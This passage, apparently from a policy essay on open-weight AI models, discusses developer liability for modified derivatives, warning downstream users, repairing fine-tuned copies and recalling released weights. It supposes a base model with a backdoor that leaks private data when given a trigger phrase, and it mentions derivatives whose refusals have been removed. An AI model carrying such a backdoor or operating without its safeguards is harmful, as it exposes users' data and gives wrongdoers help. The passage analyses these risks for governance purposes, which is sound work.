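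Whether a developer should answer for a traced derivative depends mainly on whether it could have taken a reasonable precaution that would have made a difference. The developer of a small model that provides little more information than a library may have had no useful precaution to take. If a model gives substantial help with building weapons once its refusals are removed, its developer could have tested it before release or withheld the weights, and it is hard to see why a developer that ignored those options should escape responsibility. This points towards liability for careless release rather than automatic liability for whatever a derivative does. Under that standard, a claimant would need lineage evidence that the harmful model came from the developer's weights, but would also have to show that a specific precaution was available at the time and that the modified model gave the wrongdoer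 help that other available models would not have given.

### Warning everyone downstream

Warning everyone who uses a flawed model, as software developers do with flawed libraries, would work better for some flaws than for others.

Suppose first that the large company discovers a backdoor in its base model that leaks private data when someone enters a certain phrase. Derivatives may well have inherited it. Their users, including people who prefer an uncensored model, have good reason to want a warning. The company could publish the affected versions and their hashes, and platforms could add a notice to every page that lists the model as a base. Lineage scans could then find relabelled and undeclared copies.

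Reaching the people who run the model would be harder. Of the applications in the 10a Labs study, 43% mention Ollama, a registry and program for running models on one's own computer, and 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Because some applications may mention both, notices on the two sites would reach the makers of at most 57% of them through a source they mention. Warning the three largest redistributors would cover about half of the compressed copies, if they passed the warning on.

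The bigger difference from software is that a derivative model is harder to repair. A programmer can often replace a flawed file and leave the rest of the program alone. The company can release a corrected base model, but each modifier then has to repeat the fine-tune, merge or quantisation on the new weights. Modifiers might instead be able to add the company's correction to an existing derivative if it is close enough to the base, but they would need to test the result each time. Many hobbyists have moved on to other projects and will do neither. Even in software, repairs to copied code are often slow.

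A public warning can also do harm when no fix is available. Software developers often keep a flaw secret until they have a fix, because attackers read warnings too. Old copies of a model may never be fixed, so the company might do better to warn platforms and large deployers privately before publishing the details.

Now suppose that the "flaw" is the missing safeguards. Notifying the hobbyist would be pointless because the hobbyist removed them on purpose, and most people who downloaded the model wanted them gone. A notice would help only deployers who didn't know the safeguards were missing, such as a company that picked up a relabelled copy for its customer service. Warning everyone might advertise the uncensored model to people who had not heard of it.

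No one can take back the downloaded files in either case. The EU's code of practice includes a commitment to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its risks become unacceptable, but recalling downloaded weights can only mean deleting the official copies, asking other hosts to do the same and telling deployers to stop. A deployer who carries on after being told to stop can no longer claim ignorance. Removing that excuse might be the most useful thing a notice could achieve for the nameless chatbot, but the sender would first have to find out who runs it.
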